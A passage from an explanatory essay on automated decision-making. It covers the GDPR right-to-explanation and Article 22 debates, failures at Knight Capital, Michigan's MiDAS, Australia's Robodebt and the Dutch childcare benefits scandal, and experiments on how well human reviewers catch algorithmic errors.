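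This could mean a general description of the system or the reasons for one result. In the Finnish case, a general description would explain how the scoring worked, while the reasons for the result would include how the applicant's sex and mother tongue affected it.

After the EU adopted the GDPR in 2016, many commentators said it would give people the reasons for every automated decision. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi disagreed, because recital 71 lists an explanation of the decision among the safeguards but Article 22 does not. An earlier draft had contained such a right, so its absence from the final articles looked deliberate. Article 13's duty to inform people also arises when the controller collects the data, before there is any decision to explain. Since Article 15 uses the same words, they argued that it too requires only a general account of how the system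 works, which they called a "right to be informed".

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that the information has to be meaningful to the person who receives it. Someone who wants to contest a decision needs to know enough about it to find a mistake. They read Articles 13 to 15 as providing a right to explanation, even though the articles don't use that word, and argued that the content of the explanation should depend on what people need to exercise their other rights.

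The argument from timing is persuasive for Article 13 but weaker for Article 15, since a person can ask for access after a refusal. The practical difference between the two sides also depends on the system. If a lender uses a short table of points, applicants can work out their own scores from a full general description. If it uses a model that combines thousands of variables, a rejected applicant may learn almost nothing about their own case from a list of the main factors.

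The regulators' guidelines fall between the two positions. In them, the regulators say Article 15 requires information about likely consequences "rather than an explanation of a particular decision". But they add that the information should be full enough for people to understand the reasons for the decision, and that complexity is no excuse for withholding it. A lender that rejects an application should describe the main characteristics it considered, the source of that information and its relevance, but need not publish its algorithm.

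The Centre for Information Policy Leadership welcomed that limit. It argued that disclosing source code would only confuse most people, could expose trade secrets, and might help someone cheat, for example by showing them how a tax authority selects people for audit. These are good arguments against publishing a whole system, but much weaker ones against telling one applicant which facts led to a refusal. The EU's Court of Justice did not rule on what Article 15 requires until 2025.

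### A prohibition or a right to invoke?

Belgium and Norway had already disagreed under the old directive about whether the rule was a prohibition or a right that people had to invoke, and the wording of Article 22 did not settle the question. A prohibition would require an organisation to have an exception before it automates a decision, whereas a right would let it go ahead until someone objects.

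The regulators interpreted the rule as a prohibition. Their main textual argument was that recital 71 describes when automated decisions "should be allowed", which implies that otherwise they are not. They also argued that a prohibition protects people even if they take no action. The consent exception supports this reading, because a rule that applied only to people who objected would hardly need an exception for people who had agreed.

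The think tank gave several arguments for reading Article 22 as a right that people must exercise themselves, rather than a ban. The article begins with a "right", as do the articles on access and erasure, which work that way. It is in the chapter on individual rights, and Article 12 requires controllers to "facilitate the exercise" of the rights in Articles 15 to 22, which makes little sense for a ban. The drafters also worded a ban explicitly in Article 9, which states that processing sensitive data "shall be prohibited". An early draft of the rule on automated decisions had allowed them "only if" an exception applied, but the final version dropped those words. A separate EU directive on police data, adopted on the same day as the GDPR, explicitly requires countries to prohibit comparable decisions.

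The think tank's practical argument was that a ban would block useful systems. Banks that screen customers for money laundering cannot sensibly ask suspects for consent, and where the screening follows a regulator's expectations rather than a statute, the exception for decisions authorised by law may not apply. The think tank proposed letting organisations rely instead on their "legitimate interests", a legal ground that requires them to weigh their own needs against people's rights. Anyone affected could still demand human review, before or after the decision.

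The think tank has a respectable case on the wording alone, but its proposal has a serious weakness because people can invoke a right only if they know that a machine is deciding and understand what they can do about it. The GDPR's information duties help only if people read and understand a notice. In 2023, the Court of Justice read the rule as a prohibition.

The choice between the two readings matters less for many loans and jobs. If the contract exception applies, the organisation may automate the decision under either reading, and a person reviews it only on request. The choice matters most when no exception applies, because a prohibition then bars automated decisions from the first case onward.

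### Three decisions

Article 22 normally applies when software refuses an online credit application and nobody reviews it, because Recital 71 gives this as an example of a decision with significant effects. The lender will probably rely on the contract exception and must be able to show that full automation is necessary. It must also explain the logic and provide a reviewer who can reverse the refusal.

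These duties would have helped the Finnish applicant, who at first got no reasons. But Article 22 does not specify which factors a lender should use. Bygrave read the older rule as requiring a critical review of the criteria but not a change to them, so a reviewer could have refused the loan again.

Recital 71 also mentions online recruitment without human intervention. An automatic rejection leaves a jobless applicant still without a job, but Bygrave argued that a decision can affect someone significantly even if it leaves their situation unchanged.

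Suppose an employer receives 20,000 applications and a recruiter reads only the 200 that the software ranks highest. The other 19,800 rejections are still decisions made by software alone, because nobody considered those applications. Under the guidelines, automatic sifting may be necessary when applications arrive in the tens of thousands. The employer could then use the contract exception, but each rejected applicant could ask for a person to review the decision. An employer with 60 applications would find it much harder to show that it needed software to reject applicants without human review. Consent would be a weak alternative, for the reason the Commission gave in 1992.

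A fashion shop might target an advertisement at women aged 25 to 35 in the Brussels region who seem likely to be interested in clothes. Software chooses who sees it, and each choice is arguably a decision. But the regulators consider that this kind of advertising typically has no effect as significant as a legal one, so Article 22 does not apply. Under Article 21, people can still object to the use of their data for direct marketing, and the company must then stop.

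The answer can change if the advertiser exploits a weakness. The guidelines describe someone in financial difficulty who regularly sees advertisements for high-interest loans, takes out the loans and falls further into debt. The think tank had objected to a similar gambling example in the draft, arguing that advertisers cannot know who is vulnerable without collecting more data. That is a fair defence for the fashion shop, but not for a lender that selects people because its data show they are short of money.

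## 2010 to 2023: four failures of systems that acted on many cases at once

Article 22's safeguards apply to one person at a time, so when one system handles thousands of cases, a fault can do most of its damage before anyone asks for a review. This happened at an American stockbroker in 2012, at Michigan's unemployment agency from 2013, in Australia's welfare system from 2015, and in the Dutch tax administration over much of the same decade. The central step in the Australian system was a division by 26, and none of the four systems used anything like today's generative models.

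### Knight Capital: 45 minutes in 2012

Knight Capital handled roughly a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router split customers' "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent these to exchanges. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, reconstructed the failure of 1 August 2012 in a settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

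Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. A counter in that code tracked the shares traded and stopped the child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it. In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The new code reused the on-off flag that had once activated Power Peg. The technician who copied the new code to the router's eight servers missed one, and nobody checked the work.

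When the market opened, the flag started Power Peg on the eighth server. The server had no working counter, so it kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. It produced 4 million trades from 212 customer orders, an average of nearly 19,000 per order.

Nobody at Knight approved individual orders, which would have been impossible at about 1,500 trades a second. Staff instead watched the firm's positions on a tool that sent no alerts, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior employees saw a large position building up in one account at the opening, but could not quickly tell where it came from. The firm had no procedure for disconnecting a faulty system, so its technicians tried to repair the router while it was still trading. In doing so, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which started Power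 Peg on those too.

Staff had also missed an earlier warning. From about 8:01 that morning, before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent them 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

After about 45 minutes, Knight had bought $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold $3.15 billion of others. It lost more than $460 million. Its trades also moved the market, so other investors got better or worse prices than they otherwise would have.

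The missing counter was a defect in the software, but it had been harmless for seven years. It led to a disaster because management kept dead code on live servers, let one technician install new code unchecked, and had no means of stopping the router. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have averted the event. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks traded on test data by mistake and lost nearly $7.5 million, but its fixes addressed only that problem.

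### Limits set in advance and a means of stopping

The SEC's Market Access Rule, adopted in November 2010, was already in place. It requires a broker to have automated controls that block an order before it reaches the market if the order would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital threshold, exceeds set limits on price or size, or appears to be a duplicate. It does not require anyone to review each order. The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. Knight's chief executive had certified only that the firm had "processes" to comply.

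Knight had limits, but they were the wrong kind or had no effect. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not block further orders. Knight's unwanted positions came to about $6.65 billion. If they grew evenly, a block at $2 million would have taken effect in about a second. Another control kept order prices within 9.5% of the market price. It could not have helped much, because the problem was the number of orders rather than their prices, and it didn't apply to orders that arrived before the opening, as the 212 had.

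Knight paid a $12 million penalty and agreed to hire an independent consultant to examine its controls. The SEC (2013) said the case was its first enforcement action under the rule. The law firm WilmerHale, in *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, told brokers that the SEC expected controls that could halt a system when it behaved abnormally.

European law spells this out in more detail. Article 17 of MiFID II, the EU's main financial markets directive, has applied to algorithmic trading since January 2018, and Delegated Regulation 2017/589 sets out the controls. Firms must limit the price, value and volume of orders and the number of messages they send to an exchange. After a set number of repeated executions, the system must switch itself off until a designated employee turns it back on, which is close to the control Knight lacked. Firms must also be able to cancel all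 their unexecuted orders at once, which the regulation calls "kill functionality", and their monitoring systems must raise alerts within five seconds. Exchanges must be able to halt trading when prices move sharply.

Under these rules, people act before and after the trades, choosing the limits, watching for alerts and deciding when it is safe to restart. Later proposals for controlling AI agents use the same idea.

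Limits of this kind catch only faults that look unusual. They would not stop a router that made slightly bad trades all year within every threshold. They still suit trading, because a runaway system soon produces extreme numbers. Knight also had a strong reason to notice the fault because it was losing its own money, whereas the Michigan agency collected money from its mistakes.

### Michigan: fraud findings without an investigator

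From 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency let a computer system, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), decide that people had obtained benefits by fraud. According to the trade magazine Government Technology, MiDAS ran without human backup in this period and reopened cases from as far back as 2007.

According to the claimants who sued in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, which a federal appeals court decided in 2019, MiDAS compared claimants' reports with their employers'. If the two did not match, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, often through an online account that the person had stopped using when the benefits ended. Anyone who did not answer within ten days could receive a fraud finding. The system also spread a person's earnings for a quarter evenly over its weeks, so someone who worked in January and lost the job in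 February could appear to have earned wages while claiming benefits.

A mismatch shows that somebody's figure is wrong, but the claimant or the employer may have made an honest mistake. Fraud requires intent, and a missed questionnaire is almost no evidence of intent.

No person reviewed a mismatch before the system made an accusation, and the system applied the same rule to every file. Michigan Public reported in *State review* (2016) that the system flagged 53,633 cases as fraud in less than two years. The state then re-examined some of them with the US Department of Labor. According to Michigan Building Trades (2017), 20,965 of the 22,427 re-examined findings, or 93%, were not fraud.

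The 93% applies only to cases that the computer decided alone, although headlines at the time often applied it to every finding. The agency then began reviewing about 28,000 other cases in which staff had played some part. In May 2017, with roughly half of these done, the agency put the share reversed at about 47.5% (*Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017). The Associated Press (2017) gave about 44%. The error rate was much lower in cases with staff involvement, though still terrible for accusations of fraud, and the two groups may have contained different kinds of cases.

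Appeals had already suggested that many fraud findings were wrong. *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (Open Minds, 2017) reports that the state auditor found in February 2016 that only 8% of appeals had ended with the fraud finding upheld. This alone would be weak evidence, because people who have done nothing wrong are more likely to appeal, but the later review of cases in general found nearly the same figure. The auditor also found that in 2014 the agency had not given proper notice to people it accused, so many could not appeal in time. The full review came only after Sander Levin, a member of Congress from Michigan, pressed for it.

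The worst part for the people accused was the penalty, which state law set at 400%, so a person told to repay $2,000 would owe another $8,000. The head of the agency said it could not lower the penalty on its own, the Associated Press reported. Even perfectly accurate software would have imposed it. The software did make the false matches, and it counted a failure to respond as proof of fraud. Managers decided that the agency could accuse someone of fraud without anyone reading the file.

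Those managers could also see how fast the agency's fund for penalties and interest was growing, which should have alarmed them. According to MIRS News Service, it grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years. A weekly cap on fraud findings, like the caps brokers have on orders, would have made someone ask why there were so many findings, though it would not have identified which people were innocent.

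The agency stopped automatic fraud findings in August 2015, and employees now investigate and decide cases. A court settlement made the change binding, as the agency described in *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). The state apologised and replaced the agency's director. By August 2017 the state was refunding more than $20.8 million, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's announcement, *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). In 2022 Michigan's highest court ruled that claimants could sue the state for damages, and the state agreed to pay another $20 million.

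### Robodebt: a yearly income divided by 26

Australia made a similar mistake on a much larger scale. Its welfare payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight. From July 2015 the Department of Human Services compared people's reported earnings with their tax records, which give a figure for a longer period, usually a year. The department divided that figure evenly across the fortnights and treated the result as income. The public called the scheme Robodebt.

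For example, a person might earn A$26,000 between July and December, then lose the job and claim benefits from January to June. A year has 26 fortnights, 13 in each half.

| | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Benefit claimed | No | Yes |
| Earnings the person reported | None required | A$0 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |

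The person reported their income correctly, but averaging makes it look as if they hid A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. Suppose, for simplicity, that the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight. An income of A$1,000 would then reduce the benefit by A$450 a fortnight, producing a debt over 13 fortnights of A$5,850 that the person does not owe.

Averaging gives the right answer for people with a steady income all year, but many people on benefits do not have one. The method was especially unreliable for students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide, according to an article on the policy site Austaxpolicy by an expert who wrote a report for the later inquiry. The errors were therefore correlated and fell on people with irregular work, whom the benefit system exists to support.

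The department knew the method was inaccurate before Robodebt began. Its own analysis in 2014 found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amount staff worked out by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). The figure does not measure the size of the differences. Staff had seldom used averaging before Robodebt, and when they did, they usually had the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the income had been regular.

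Robodebt shifted the burden of proof to welfare recipients. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the department invited recipients to rebut the inference that they had under-reported their income, and demanded repayment if they did not. Some claims went back to the 2010–11 tax year, so people might need payslips that were at least five years old. Others never knew about the request. Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019) recounts that Deanna Amato's letters went to an old address. The government added a penalty, raised a debt of A$2,754 and seized her tax refund.

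In a 2015 trial of the process with 2,600 people, about 60% did not respond. This was far more than the department had assumed, but it went ahead with the scheme. It later defended the scheme by saying that about 80% of the letters it sent in the second half of 2016 had ended in a debt. Critics called the remaining 20% an error rate. Neither figure measured errors, because a letter could end in a debt if the recipient merely failed to disprove it.

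People took part in Robodebt at several stages. Staff ran the process by hand for the first year, but the use of averaging still rose dramatically. The online system went live in July 2016. After public criticism grew in December 2016 and early 2017, the minister added a manual step before the department could calculate a debt from averaged income. That did not help much either, because employees were still applying an unlawful formula. Those who questioned the formula had no power to change it. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raised concerns with her superiors in 2016. In January 2017 she wrote to the head of the department, who did not engage with her concerns.

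The scheme continued despite repeated warnings about its legality. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the legislation, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The basic objection, as the Law Society Journal explains, is that a yearly figure cannot establish what someone earned in a particular fortnight. The 2015 Cabinet proposal did not mention averaging and claimed that the way of assessing income would not change. In 2017 officials withheld information from the Ombudsman, whose report then found that the scheme was operating lawfully. In March of that year an appeals tribunal ruled that averaging alone was too little evidence for a debt. The department did not appeal and kept raising debts the same way.

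An appeal that corrected only one person's case therefore did little to protect others from a fault in the method. In the Finnish credit case, the tribunal used its power to forbid the method for everyone. Australia dropped its method for everyone only after Amato and another recipient, Madeleine Masterton, took the government to the Federal Court in 2019. The government did not resolve the dispute by cancelling or recalculating either woman's debt, and in September its Solicitor-General advised that averaging did not comply with the law. The government gave up debts based solely on averaging in November and closed the scheme in June 2020.

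When Justice Jonathan Beach of the Federal Court approved a second settlement, he recorded in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026) that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of around A$4,000 each. It recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government had expected the wider package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, but The New Daily (2026) puts the cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The new settlement accounts for up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation. The Royal Commission that examined the scheme also heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide, and was confident that these were not the only such deaths.

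Computers caused little of this. Anyone could do the division on paper, and in the first year staff effectively did. Automation mattered because it reduced the work needed for each accusation, so the department could send letters to far more people than its investigators could have looked into. The statute was sound, but the department disregarded it. Pressure to save money and officials' readiness to conceal the problem explain much of the rest. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two of six people referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had misled officials during the preparation of the Cabinet proposal, and the other had misled the Ombudsman. The Commission did not recommend prosecution, because key admissions were not admissible in a criminal court.

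The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made two recommendations about automation. It called for a consistent legal framework in which people have a clear route to a review, government websites explain in plain language how automated decisions work, and independent experts can examine the rules and algorithms. It also suggested a body with the power to audit automated decision systems for fairness, bias and ease of use. The Australian Government accepted all 56 of the Commission's numbered recommendations, some only in principle. The legal scholar Terry Carney, in *Access to Welfare Justice After the Robodebt Royal Commission*, argues that the reforms protect individuals better but do little about the structural causes. Robodebt supports that view, since the scheme ran for more than four years even though department lawyers, a tribunal and an Ombudsman were already in place.

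### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal: people in every case

The Dutch system appeared safer because the software only chose which files a person would check. The Netherlands pays parents part of the cost of childcare in advance and settles the exact amount later. From 2013 the tax administration's benefits office used a risk classification model to score applications, and officials manually checked those with the highest scores. The model had learned from earlier applications that staff had judged correct or incorrect. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model worked and reports that one of its risk indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

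The official who received a file could not see why the model had given it a high score, and so could not judge whether the reason was a suspicious invoice or a foreign passport. Knowing only that the family had been rated a risk invited the official to look for a fault. The paperwork in the Dutch case made this worse, because childcare benefit involves contracts, invoices, hours and income estimates, and a determined official could find something missing in many honest families' files.

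Choosing whom to check can be unfair even if every check is accurate. Suppose two groups of 10,000 families each make small mistakes in 10% of their applications. If the model sends 2,000 families from the first group for checks and 200 from the second, officials will find about 200 mistakes in the first group and 20 in the second. The first group suffers ten times the consequences for the same conduct. If the office feeds those results back into the model without allowing for how it chose the cases, the first group will look ten times as risky. Checking a random sample of files from each group would show that both make mistakes at the same rate.

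Parents had to pay part of the childcare cost themselves. Under the law as officials and judges read it, the office reclaimed the entire year's benefit from parents who could not prove that they had paid their full share.

A family might receive a €10,000 benefit towards childcare that cost €12,000. If the parent could prove only €11,500 of the costs, a proportionate recalculation would reduce the benefit to about €9,583, and the parent would repay about €417. Under the all-or-nothing approach, the parent had to repay all €10,000. The office also refused payment plans to parents it accused of intent or gross negligence, so a family could lose its home over a missing receipt.

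Human investigators chose some of the victims without the model. They investigated childminding agencies that they suspected of fraud, and then treated the agencies' customers as suspects too. In 2014 the office stopped the benefits of roughly 300 families who used one agency, before it had established that any particular family had done something wrong. One official's instruction about a whole group can produce correlated errors, just as a model can.

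Parents who appealed faced the same rule, because for years the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, accepted that the law required full repayment. Humans checked the parents' cases, decided them and judged the appeals, but this did not help because each applied the same harsh rule and started from the office's suspicion. More careful reading by the official who opened the file would have spared some families, but not the parent with the €500 gap.

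The National Ombudsman criticised the office's treatment of the agency's customers in 2017. A lawyer for the parents, two members of parliament and journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws kept pursuing the matter until a parliamentary committee investigated. In its December 2020 report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), the committee held the tax administration, ministers, parliament and the administrative courts responsible. The government resigned the following month. A second parliamentary inquiry again found failures in all three branches of the state in its 2024 report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to People and the Law").

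The government first put the number of affected parents at about 26,000, and has since recognised more than 30,000. Each is entitled to at least €30,000, and compensation will cost billions of euros in total. In 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data, including in the risk model. In 2022 it imposed another fine of €3.7 million for a separate fraud blacklist of more than 270,000 people, many of whom did not know they were on it.

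Article 22 of the GDPR would have been hard for these parents to use, since an official did examine the flagged files. The authority relied instead on the requirements that processing be lawful and fair, which apply whether or not a person makes the final decision. The benefits office stopped using nationality as a risk indicator in October 2018, which made the selection of families less discriminatory. But parents with a gap in their paperwork still had to repay everything until October 2019, when the Council of State changed its reading of the law and allowed the office to reclaim only what a family had been overpaid.

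## Since 2019: whether human reviewers catch a machine's errors

Dutch officials checked every file that the risk model flagged, but honest families still lost their benefits. A scandal like that is not a controlled test, so it cannot show how well people usually correct a machine. From 2019, researchers ran experiments in which they knew the right answers. They looked for automation bias and for its opposite, algorithm aversion, which leads reviewers to reject good advice because a machine gave it.

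### Risk scores for bail and loans

Many American courts give judges a score that predicts whether a defendant will cause trouble if released before trial. For *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) recruited 554 people through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks and showed each person short profiles of 25 real defendants. The participants estimated the chance that each defendant, if released, would miss court or be arrested again. For 304 participants, the profiles included a score from a model that Green and Chen had built to resemble those courts use.

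The courts had released all these defendants, so Green and Chen could grade every estimate against what happened, on a scale where 1 is perfect. People working alone averaged 0.756, people who saw the score averaged 0.786, and the score alone got 0.807. Among defendants who caused no trouble, the false alarm rate was 17.7% for people alone, 14.8% for people who saw the score, and 10.1% for the score alone.

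Seeing the score therefore improved people's estimates, but their changes to it made it less accurate on balance. Fewer than a quarter of those who saw the score outperformed it. Participants who were more confident performed worse, and their opinions of the score's accuracy were unrelated to how accurate it had been on their cases.

The model did not use race, but the profiles stated it. When the score was higher than people's unaided estimates, its upward influence on their predictions was 26% stronger for black defendants than for white ones. Participants also predicted a higher risk than the score did in 30% of their predictions about black defendants, against 22% for white defendants, partly because they reacted to earlier arrests and convictions that the score already counted.

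The participants were members of the public, and half of them finished the task within 12 minutes, so haste may explain some of the result. Judges have more experience and more at stake, but they do not necessarily use scores well. Green and Chen cite Kentucky, which made risk scores compulsory in bail decisions in 2011. The tool recommended release without money bail for 90% of defendants, but the share actually released that way rose only slightly, to 35%, and then gradually fell back.

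Later in 2019, Green and Chen's *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* repeated the bail task with 1,156 people and added a loan task with 732. It presented the score in five ways in each task. The skill a reviewer most needs is relying more on the score when it is more accurate, and people did this in only one of the ten combinations.

A risk score can also change how people weigh risk against other goals. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2020), participants who saw risk scores became more averse to risk and granted 8.3% less government aid. Better predictions did not necessarily lead to better decisions, because officials who grant aid have goals besides avoiding losses.

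### Officials, recruiters and bankers

In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands about school teachers' employment. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had made the prediction and told others that a human expert had.

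In the first two experiments, with 605 and 904 participants, people followed the algorithm no more than the expert. This is evidence that people don't defer to machines in particular, but someone who defers to advice from any source is still a poor reviewer. In the second experiment, participants also followed advice more readily when it matched an ethnic stereotype, whether the algorithm or the expert gave it.

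In the third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, the researchers again found no special deference to the algorithm. This time they also found no effect of stereotypes. They suggested that the childcare benefits scandal, then recent news, had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, awareness can improve review, but one experiment cannot separate the scandal's effect from other differences between the civil servants and the earlier participants.

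The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested people in jobs where AI is already used for advice. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the experiment with 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between two applicants and earned more for choosing well. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock or decided how much of a loan to repay.

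Of the professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from a "fair" AI model that did not use gender or nationality, and 477 had advice from a "generic" model that used both. The generic model strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the professionals which model they had and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

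The warning made no measurable difference, because the professionals were as likely to follow one model as the other. They followed neither very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the main fault was algorithm aversion, and EU Policy Lab (2024), the Commission team behind the project, wrote that the overseers "largely ignored AI advice".

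The generic model's bias still affected the professionals' decisions. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women. That preference disappeared with the fair model. With the generic model, professionals tended to favour men and also discriminated against Italians. A reviewer can reject nearly half of a machine's recommendations and still pass on its bias, because a small influence in the same direction adds up over many decisions.

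The study's design limited what these reviewers could contribute. They saw the same facts about each applicant that were available to the AI, and could not meet applicants or request documents. In follow-up interviews with 13 of them, participants thought their value lay in judging an applicant's particular situation. They also said they would put their employer's guidelines ahead of their own view of fairness.

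### When people and machines do better together

Individual experiments can mislead, so Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They compared people working with AI against whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. They measured the difference with Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation of the results so that different tasks can be compared on one scale.

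People and AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23), but better than people alone (g = 0.64). A company can therefore truthfully advertise how much AI helped its staff even if the staff made the AI's answers worse.

The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. Where people alone beat the AI, the combination beat both, with a g of 0.46. Where the AI alone beat people, adding people made the results worse than the AI's own, with a g of −0.54. An experiment that gave the same kind of help on different tasks illustrates both patterns:

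| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust their own answer. Across the experiments, neither explanations of the AI's reasoning nor displays of its confidence made a significant difference. On average, there were losses on tasks with a fixed set of possible answers, such as approve or refuse, and gains on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, though the gains were too uncertain to rule out no effect.

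This finding is a problem for anyone who relies on review as a safeguard, because organisations have the most reason to automate tasks that software already does better than their staff. But the results varied greatly between experiments, most of the tasks were artificial, and the analysis measured average performance. An organisation might accept slightly lower average accuracy in exchange for a reviewer who reliably stops the worst mistakes.

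### Whether newer models change the picture

Research with language models has so far been more worrying. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to screen job applicants with advice from a simulated AI whose racial biases approximated those of real systems. People chose applicants of every group at equal rates when they had no advice or neutral advice, but they chose the group the AI favoured up to 90% of the time when the advice was biased.

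That is far more deference than the Joint Research Centre found. One possible reason is that the applicants in the American experiment were equally qualified, so nothing in a file contradicted the advice. Reviewers would have the same difficulty with the Finnish loan applicant, whose unfair treatment was visible only by comparison with someone else.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) found that even doctors trained in the use of AI diagnosed less accurately when its advice contained errors. The trial gave 44 of these doctors in Pakistan six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the advice on three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored about 73% on diagnosis, against about 85% for the others. The trial was small, and the doctors could not order another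 test, as they could with a real patient.

Neither experiment used the models of late 2026, which are much stronger. Better models make fewer mistakes for a reviewer to catch, but they also beat people at more tasks, and Vaccaro and colleagues found that human involvement lowered performance on such tasks. Errors may also be harder to notice when they are rare. In the galaxy experiment described earlier, people's accuracy fell when nearly all the images had the same answer.

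### Cigna: 1.2 seconds a case

These participants all looked at the cases, but in March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had been rejecting claims without opening the patients' files. Cigna's software, PxDx, compared the test or procedure on a claim with a list of diagnoses for which the company considered it necessary. When the two did not match, the software passed the claim to a doctor, who could reject a batch of such claims with one electronic signature.

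According to internal records that ProPublica obtained, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours, whereas reviews of four minutes each would have taken 20,000. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit 50 denials.

Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was a simple tool for matching codes, not AI, and that it sped up payment for routine tests. It added that the reviews took place after treatment, so they did not deny anyone care. That last point is fair, but a patient whose insurer refuses to pay may still receive the bill.

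The doctors could not have read the files in 1.2 seconds, but that does not show how many denials were wrong, since a mismatch between diagnosis and test is sometimes a good reason not to pay. Appeals could not settle that either, because Cigna had expected only about 5% of patients to appeal, according to ProPublica.

Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023, in *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*. They argued that their insurance plans promised that a doctor would decide medical necessity, and that the software had decided it instead. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some claims and let others continue, ruling only on whether the allegations, if true, would support a case.

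Cigna had a licensed doctor's name on every denial, which would have satisfied a rule requiring only a doctor's signature. European regulators would not count such a signature as meaningful human involvement.

### Ben Green's case against oversight requirements

Ben Green built on his experiments with Chen in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examined 41 policies that restrict fully automated decisions, preserve officials' discretion or require meaningful human input. He argued that all of them depend on people recognising when an algorithm is wrong, which the evidence suggests they cannot do reliably.

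He also argued that such policies can do harm, because a promise of human review makes a flawed system easier to defend and may lead an agency to adopt software it could not otherwise have justified. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a commercial risk score, at sentencing. The court required a written warning about the score's limits and relied on courts to use their discretion, though Green and Chen's participants were poor at exercising that kind of discretion.

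The other harm is that when an official approves a bad recommendation, the agency and the software company can blame the official, who may have had little time, information or power to refuse. Researchers call such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. Reviewers may respond by protecting themselves. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) notes that people sometimes follow a computer's advice to reduce their own responsibility.

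Green proposes requiring the agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public would then have a chance to examine and approve the plan before the agency adopted it.

The best evidence against the broadest version of his argument comes from child protection in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Hotline staff there use a risk score to help decide which reports of suspected abuse to investigate. A technical fault made the software display some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

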